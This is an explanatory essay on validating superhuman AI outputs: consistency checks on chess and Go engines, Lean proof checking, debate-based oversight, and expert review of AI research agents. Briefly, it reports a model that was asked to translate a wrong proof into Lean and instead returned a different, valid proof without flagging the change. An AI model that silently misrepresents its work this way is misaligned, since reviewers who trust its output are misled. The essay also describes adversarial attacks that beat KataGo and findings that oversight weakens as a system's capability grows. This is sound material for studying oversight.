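Suppose a system gets one output in 10,000 wrong, and an expert objects to half of its wrong outputs and a fifth of its right ones. By the formula used for the radiologist's objections, only about one in 4,000 of the expert's objections is correct. If the checker applies an exact rule instead, $f$, the share of right outputs that draw an objection, is zero, because correct outputs never break the rule. Violations become rarer as the system improves, but every one still reveals an error, even if the system gets only one output in a million wrong. But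 $s$, the share of errors the checker catches, may be very small, because most errors break no rule that anyone can state.

### Four rules for a chess engine

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied such rules to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays chess better than any person. Leela gives each position a value between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and 1, a certain win. Nobody can say whether 0.31 is the right value for a difficult position. The researchers therefore used metamorphic relations, which compare the values of related positions:

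- **Forced moves:** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who should win, so the value should stay the same.
- **Board symmetries:** Only pawns and castling depend on which way the board faces. In a position without them, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the value.
- **Mirrored positions:** If White and Black exchange their arrangements and the turn to move passes to the other colour, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
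- **Recommended moves:** Playing the move that Leela rates best should leave the value almost unchanged, because the value already assumes good play.

The rule for recommended moves is only approximate, since the result becomes a little more certain as a game goes on. Fluri and colleagues did not count such small changes as failures.

The test of the symmetry rule used 200,000 random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces and no pawns, and compared each with seven rotated or reflected versions. The tests of the other rules each used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games.

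Suppose Leela values a pawnless position at 0.5, but values the same position at 0.1 after someone turns the board around (both figures are invented). The true value $v$ is the same for both boards. For any two evaluations $a$ and $b$ of the same thing,

$$|a - v| + |b - v| \;\ge\; |a - b|$$

The two errors therefore add up to at least 0.4, so at least one evaluation is wrong by 0.2 or more. A beginner who knows how the pieces move can follow this argument without knowing who is winning.

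The table gives the share of tests in which the evaluations differed by more than a given amount. For board symmetries, it uses the largest difference among the versions of each position.

| Rule | Tests | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
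| Mirrored positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela was usually consistent, but it seriously misjudged about 1,200 of the 200,000 positions (0.6%) in at least one orientation. It did best on mirrored positions, perhaps because it is designed to score every position from the viewpoint of the player to move, and so treats the two colours alike.

Sometimes it is clear which evaluation was wrong. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended moving a black rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it gave Black 0%, because the move let White checkmate.

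### More search and a harder look

Searching further ahead reduces these failures, though slowly. On recommended moves, 11.2% of Leela's evaluations changed by more than 0.25 when it did no search. The standard 400 steps of search lowered this to 0.2%, and 3,200 steps lowered it to 0.03%. Fluri and colleagues found that eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of failure they counted.

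A program also searched for failures. It started with 1,000 random positions, kept those whose evaluation by Leela changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process. In 50,000 positions, it found up to nine times as many of the worst failures as random sampling did, although the numbers were small (roughly 45 positions compared with 5 for differences above 0.75). Even so, the results suggest that random tests can make a strong system look more reliable than it would be against someone looking for its faults.

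Playing strength was a poor guide to consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, both adjusted to play about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network valued mirrored positions differently by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of tests. The version with an older, handwritten evaluation did so in only 1.4%, apparently because it needed about 50 times as much search to reach the same strength. These figures are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win sooner, which exaggerates its differences. *A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation* (2025) describes other work that found that Stockfish was much more consistent on positions from real games when it searched more deeply. In that work, each position had a depth beyond which the rules revealed no differences.

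Most of Leela's failures probably have little effect on its results. The highest failure rate comes from artificial positions that rarely occur in master games, and an engine that misjudges one real position in 500 can still beat every human. The failures matter more to someone who relies on Leela's evaluation of a particular position, or who uses it against an opponent that can steer the game towards positions it misjudges.

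### How a weak player beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go AI. Each program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, could look up KataGo's evaluation of any position, and learned only from its own moves. It therefore learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes rather than to play Go well.

The first program got KataGo to pass too early and then passed as well, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. The program won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another program, which found a more serious weakness.

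The second program lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then captures the whole group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate also stayed too high after its mistake in the fourth game against Lee Sedol.

With 4,096 steps of search per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to a program that human amateurs beat. It lost 72% of 50 games even with 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Ratings such as Elo cannot represent these results because they are based on the assumption that a player who beats a stronger opponent will usually beat weaker ones too.

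People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since beaten several more leading Go programs the same way.

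So people can sometimes be right to object to a superhuman player's moves. But this objection is more like Meehl's broken leg than like the complaints about move 37, because it rests on a fact that anyone can check without a feeling for what a good move looks like. They can count the empty points around the ring, and the capture then confirms the result.

The weakness probably has little effect on KataGo's analysis of ordinary games. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Years of use had not revealed it, which is a good reason to train opponents to look for such faults.

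### Defences that stop only the last attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training new opponents against each.

In one of the other two defences, KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The second used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so its developer suspected that it had learned a local way of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

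| Defended program | Search steps per move | Best new opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
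| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers beat every defence, and they usually needed only a fraction of the computing power used to train the defended program. The rows don't rank the defences fairly, since the programs differ in strength and the attackers had different amounts of training. Most attackers still captured rings, with small variations that a human would find no harder to handle. The vision transformer's losses suggest that the network design was not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots.

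The 91% in the first row comes from a different trick. The opponent gets KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from recapturing. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs even marks the moves the rule forbids.

The defences did force attackers to use more resources, and defending against any single known attack took few resources. But a developer who retested the defended KataGo with the original attack would have found nothing wrong. Testing a rule after building it into training has the same problem, and both cases need a new test. The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, so these win rates may not apply to later versions.

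### Forecasts that contradict each other

A forecast about 2035 can't be checked against the outcome until then, and consistency is one of the few things anyone can test in the meantime. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict quantities such as the men's 100-metre world record in successive years. The record can never get slower, but GPT-4 sometimes predicted a slower time for a later year. It clearly broke rules of this kind on 16% of the questions, and its forecasts clearly violated Bayes' rule in 58.8% of cases.

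Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and measured each violation by how much money a gambler could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents. He collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins. In their version, the forecaster's prices adjust as people bet, and the guaranteed profit from its probabilities $p$ for an event and $q$ for the opposite event is

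$$V(p, q) = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

If $p$ and $q$ add up to 1, the profit is zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for a failure. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057. The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1 because an event with a 1% chance is very different from one with an 11% chance.

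OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed this test on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles.

To find out whether consistency indicates accuracy, Paleka and colleagues also used questions whose answers had since become known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. One rule was a good guide to accuracy. Under this rule, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A happens must equal the probability of both. Across forecasters, violations of it had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the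 more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate. The sample of forecasters was small, and better models may simply do better on both measures.

Results for later models are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes are consistent. Those checks compare outcomes within a single event, which a model can probably consider together. Contradictions are more likely when someone asks related questions separately.

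In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, access to web search and separately asked it 1,587 questions and related versions of each. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100% (measured by root mean square, which gives extra weight to large gaps). They then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on each group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This reduced the typical gap to about 7 points and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The study covers one forecaster, and newer models may do better.

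### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. One that answers 50% to every question passes several of Paleka and colleagues' tests, including the one for an event and its opposite, but its answers give no information about the future. The researchers also built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts until a gambler could no longer profit from violations of a chosen rule. This made the forecasts more consistent on that rule, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

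Yuan and colleagues use an example to show that removing a contradiction between two forecasts can make one of them less accurate. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, since anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse. In their experiment, a language model without special training removed every contradiction from GPT-5.1's forecasts and made the Brier score 4% worse.

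Training on actual outcomes seems to be a safer way to improve both accuracy and consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions drawn from past news. Its forecasts became more accurate, and its consistency on Paleka and colleagues' long-term questions improved by 44% on the gambling measure and 19% on a statistical one. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several other training methods that make a model's probabilities more coherent.

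Rules also don't determine the right decision in most cases. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 against the rule that a worse criminal record should never help a suspect get bail. They asked it whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using their real records. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. Those pairs of answers are indefensible, but the rule does not show who should get bail.

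Rotating a Go board does not change the game, so a tester could have checked whether AlphaGo valued move 37 equally on a rotated board. A large difference would have proved that at least one of the values was wrong. If the values had matched, the commentators still would not have known whether the move was a mistake.

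## Validating results no expert could have produced

Consistency tests can prove that a superhuman system has made a mistake, but an output that passes them may still be bad. NASA needs positive evidence that an antenna is sound before flying it, and a mathematician needs the same for a theorem before building on it. An expert's agreement provides little such evidence if she could never have produced the result herself. The main substitutes are measuring the outcome, having a computer check a proof, helping the expert evaluate the result, and teaching her what the system has learned. All of them still depend on human judgement at some point, though usually about an easier question.

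### Building the thing and measuring it

In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. They carried radio antennas that a computer had designed by artificial evolution. This method starts with many random designs, simulates each one, and scores how well it meets the requirements, using a formula called a fitness function. It keeps the best designs, combines and alters them at random, and repeats the process.

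Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two programs that represented antennas in different ways, and built the best design from each. In tests, both outperformed the antenna that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues identify that antenna as a quadrifilar helix, which has four spiralling wires. An engineer who disliked the look of the evolved shapes could therefore judge them by comparing their measurements with those of the hand-designed antenna.

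A change to the satellites' orbit then changed what the antennas had to do. Lohn, Hornby and Linden report in *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* that the team adjusted mostly the fitness functions, and had designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month. One of these designs flew. The earlier antennas worked as well as before, but they had been tested against requirements that no longer applied. Engineers still have to get the requirements right, because they can't find out from a measurement that the requirements are wrong.

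A more recent example comes from Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, whose group uses deep learning to design wireless chips. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the group's study appeared in December 2024, and its system produced designs in hours that would have taken people weeks. The layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million programme, led by Sengupta, to develop such methods further.

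An engineer can test a chip like this without understanding it, by sending in signals of known strength and measuring what comes out. But in a conventional circuit she knows what each part does, so she can predict roughly what will happen if the chip heats up or the factory makes one line slightly too narrow. If nobody can interpret the layout, she has to measure those cases too, and she may not think of all of them.

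Measurement is cheap for a chip, and cheaper still for a Go program, whose match results are a measured outcome. It becomes expensive when the outcome that matters is rare. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, and a tester who wants that chance to be at most 5% needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

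To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with this confidence, she needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Running that many trials is practical for a chip but not for a new kind of surgery. The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble later use. KataGo's weakness with large rings, for example, went unnoticed through years of ordinary games.

When an outcome is slow to appear, people are tempted to measure something quicker instead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of these drugs raised the death rate, even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. The heartbeat measurements were accurate, but the domain knowledge linking them to survival was wrong for those drugs.

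When a model's mistakes could be harmful, testing it can itself cause harm. A trial of the uncorrected pneumonia model, for example, might have harmed patients with asthma. Developers can start with simulations and small supervised trials, but these rely on the simulator being accurate or the supervisor noticing trouble in time.

### What a proof assistant checks

A mathematical theorem has no outcome to wait for, but a computer can check its proof. The program that does this is a proof assistant, and Lean is the one behind most of the recent AI results. The procedure has three steps:

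1. Someone writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's formal language, in which each expression has one exact meaning.
2. Someone, or an AI system, writes a proof in the same language. Lean expands it into very small steps.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, by a fixed rule, from the axioms, the definitions or something it has already checked. One bad step is enough for it to reject the proof.

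An author can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry" or add new axioms, so a reviewer has to confirm that the finished proof contains neither. After that, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it convincing.

However, the kernel checks only the formal theorem, which may differ from what the author meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and someone who forgets this can prove something other than she intended. Similarly, any claim about all numbers that are both above 10 and below 5 is true because no such numbers exist, so Lean accepts a proof of it.

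*Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. Four specialists compared its formal statements with 20 original papers and judged 473 of 494 (95.7%) faithful. Lean accepted complete proofs of the 21 statements they did not judge faithful.

People make the same mistakes when they translate by hand. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal and reviewed their work. An audit by two AI models then revealed mistakes in 11. For another seven, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. According to the 2026 paper, FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 corrections of this kind.

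Checking a theorem's statement is much less work than checking its proof, because the reader needs to understand only the theorem and the definitions behind it. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) mentions a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on a network of 227 formal items, from which a tool selects 14 for people to check.

Formal proof used to be too slow for most new mathematics, but it has quickly become faster. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. As recently as May, Meta had claimed in a paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the results were full of errors. Axiom Math, a startup also covered in the column, says it found 96 errors, all minor, in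 47 published papers while formalising one famous theorem.

Proof checking doesn't help with a claim that nobody can state mathematically. Lean can check that a formula for a drug dose follows from certain assumptions about the body, but not that the assumptions are true of a patient.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They form 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's documentation as saying that roughly 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

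Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements in others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find further errors.

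We should expect errors among the results without Lean proofs, because even very good reviewers will miss some when most of the answers they check are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model attempts 4,000 problems and gets 300 right, and that its developer's reviewers accept 98% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. The developer then publishes 294 correct results and 74 incorrect ones, so a fifth of its published results are wrong. These errors are also the ones that looked most convincing. If the reviewers accept only results with Lean proofs and faithful formal statements, more failed attempts no longer lead to more published errors.

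Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, asked OpenAI to publish the failures as well. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026), he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The article also reports that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose flaws undermined their conclusions.

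Mathematicians have confirmed results more slowly than they have found errors. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, found the result useful in his own work. But as of late November nobody had verified the proof, and he doubted that anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report.

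An expert's complaint that a proof makes no sense is weaker evidence against the theorem if the proof has been checked in Lean. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found much of the text unclear or senseless. The next day, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly any human had understood the new proofs, but that this one came with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz's criticism would be a strong reason to doubt the theorem if the manuscript were an ordinary one, but it applies only to the writing if the formal statement correctly expresses the conjecture.

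So readers have to check the formal statements, and some do differ from the papers. *LeanReviewBench* describes a manuscript that requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from triangles, while the Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes on that result. Omitting a condition makes the formal theorem stronger if the condition is an assumption, but weaker if it is a property of an object the theorem proves to exist.

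### A verified theorem with an unverified paper

A formal proof can also establish a theorem without supporting the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the school-level claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave an AI model a wrong proof that factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ that product is −1, while the expression equals 1. They asked the model to translate the argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was right.

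They found the same kind of mismatch in a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The proof is meant to show that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one lemma, the paper bounds $m$ derivatives of a solution by $m+4$ derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite sum. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean version differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

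Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean proof, provided its final statement matches the theorem. Anyone who wants to reuse the paper's lemma in their own mathematics still has to check it in the ordinary way.

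The three researchers also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result covers every possible ambiguity in every possible text, so it doesn't rule out translating most theorems correctly. The 95.7% in *Paper2Lean* suggests that ordinary papers are much easier than the worst case.

In a later case, experts deliberately divided the work. On 26 October, OpenAI announced progress on the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists have used for decades. The proof covers only the theory's existence and leaves open the harder half of the problem, the mass gap. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, matched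 the problem. They said they were satisfied on 10 November. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

Their approval is much better evidence than it would have been if they had merely found 1,147 pages convincing. They judged whether a formal statement matches what physicists mean by the problem, a question they know a great deal about, and left the kernel to check the million lines. Outsiders can check the published code too, but they learn very little from it about why the theorem is true, which other mathematicians need to understand to use the ideas elsewhere.

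### Debate and other help for the judge

Most questions have no formal statement and no quick outcome, so somebody has to judge the answer. One proposal is to have AI systems help through debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which has won. Exposing the other's mistakes helps a model win. Suppose one model defends a conclusion that rests on 1,000 claims, one of which is false. The judge could never check them all, but if the opponent points to the false claim, she only has to check that one.

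Testing such a method requires questions that the judge can't answer alone but someone else can, so that it's possible to check whether the help worked. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) used exam questions from many specialist subjects and questions about long passages that participants had little time to read. Participants could chat with a language model that was often wrong. With its help, they answered more accurately than either they or the model did alone. The experiment didn't include debate, so it mainly shows that ordinary people can use an unreliable assistant to get more accurate answers than they would by simply believing it.

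Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who could not read the story. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. When the judge was a weaker language model, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

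When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges also became more accurate. Wen and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a model on human approval, but their evaluators heard from only one side. In a debate, a more persuasive model is also better at exposing an opponent's false argument. The judges also benefited because the debaters could quote the story and a program marked which quotations were genuine. An expert judging a plan for a new drug has no such text to settle disputes about the facts.

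A bigger doubt is whether these results carry over to a superhuman system. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read the story, which she could have understood herself. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tried a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer directly when only the debaters had the text, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge could see the whole problem but was less able than the debaters.

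Results from 2025 are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, found that people judged disputed factual claims, such as claims about COVID-19, about 10% more accurately with two opposing AI advisers than with one. Engels and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones in four games. They estimated that when the stronger side was 400 Elo points ahead, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and about 10% of the time in a game where the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in computer code. All four games are artificial, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that oversight failed more often as the gap widened.

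Debate also fails if a false argument is so complicated that even the honest debater can't find the mistake, though she may be sure that the conclusion is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes debate rules that would prevent this, but their mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about the arguments, and real disputes may not meet those assumptions.

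In 2026, mathematicians began to use a related tool on real research. The system, called OSVerify, reads a proof and tries to identify a specific mistake, which an expert can then check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify found errors in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined, each of which claimed to solve a central problem. Experts confirmed the errors. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

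The same notes show that an AI reviewer finding no errors is weak evidence that a proof is correct. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no errors in 12 rounds of checks on an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places, and suggested repairs. In another case, a model repaired a proof and three further AI reviews passed it, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof. Both are successes that somebody chose to report, and they don't show how often OSVerify objects to a correct step. Since an expert checks each objection, a false alarm wastes her time but doesn't make her reject a sound proof.

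### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Instead of helping an expert judge one output at a time, researchers can try to bring her closer to the system's level. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. The work appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, and had to find them without knowing what to look for. Their method works roughly as follows:

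1. Find positions where AlphaZero's search considered two plans and clearly preferred one.
2. Record the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at each step along the good plan and the worse one.
3. Look for a single direction in those numbers that separates the two plans. This direction is the candidate concept.
4. Find other positions where the concept is strongly present, and use them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. Discard the concept if the weaker version doesn't learn to choose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind.
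5. Discard the concept if games between people already express it about as well as AlphaZero's own games do.
6. Show the surviving positions to strong human players.

For the third step, let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's activity after $t$ moves of the good plan and $z_t^{-}$ its activity after $t$ moves of the worse one. The researchers look for a list of weights $v$ such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;>\; v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

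at every step, using as few non-zero weights as possible. The fourth step is the cleverest part, because a direction can separate two sets of numbers by accident. If a weaker network improves by studying examples of the concept, the examples probably contain something worth learning.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve a set of positions unaided, then studied positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers had no names for the concepts, so nobody explained them in words. All four did better after studying. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

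Four players are a very small sample. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve with probability $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%. Even improvement by all four would therefore just miss the usual 5% significance threshold. This calculation ignores how much each player improved, but a few positions per player are not enough to measure that precisely.

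The improvement could also have other causes. After seeing several of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster knows that the answer is likely to be a surprising move, and can look for one without having learned any particular concept. The second set of positions may also have been a little easier. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a comparison group that studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts being tested. The method's main drawback is that it needs grandmasters of this strength, who are few and have little time. It also requires access to the network's internal activity, which most users of a commercial system don't have.

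Using this teaching to validate the system is also circular, because the correct answers were AlphaZero's own preferred moves. Scoring professionals' Go moves with a program has the same problem. In chess, the circularity is tolerable because of AlphaZero's results against other strong players. Without such results, teaching could pass on the system's mistakes. For example, a student who learned to judge large rings from KataGo would have felt safe in positions they were about to lose.

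### Where expert review still worked

These substitutes are unnecessary when experts are still better than the system. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two research questions whose answers were not yet public. Human researchers had spent months on each question and written a paper on it for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the NeurIPS papers reviewed what the agent wrote.

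Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although before the study nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The reviewers objected to the reasoning. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data no longer resembled a model's training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

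A few failures cannot rule out every possible signal, so his objection doesn't depend on taste or on the conventions of the field. That makes it much stronger than a complaint that a Go move looks strange. The same point had come up in the agent's own final review, but the agent treated it as one complaint among many and responded to such criticism mostly by adding caveats.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind review would have avoided this, but it also has serious weaknesses. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The study covered only two questions, so it is limited evidence about AI research in general,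 although a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of them went much the same way.

The agents' automated reviewer agreed with the human reviewers, since it never recommended accepting a draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have agreed too. Testing whether the automated reviewer can recognise good research would require giving it good papers as well. The human reviewers would need the same test, because they have not yet reviewed an agent's paper that is better than their own.
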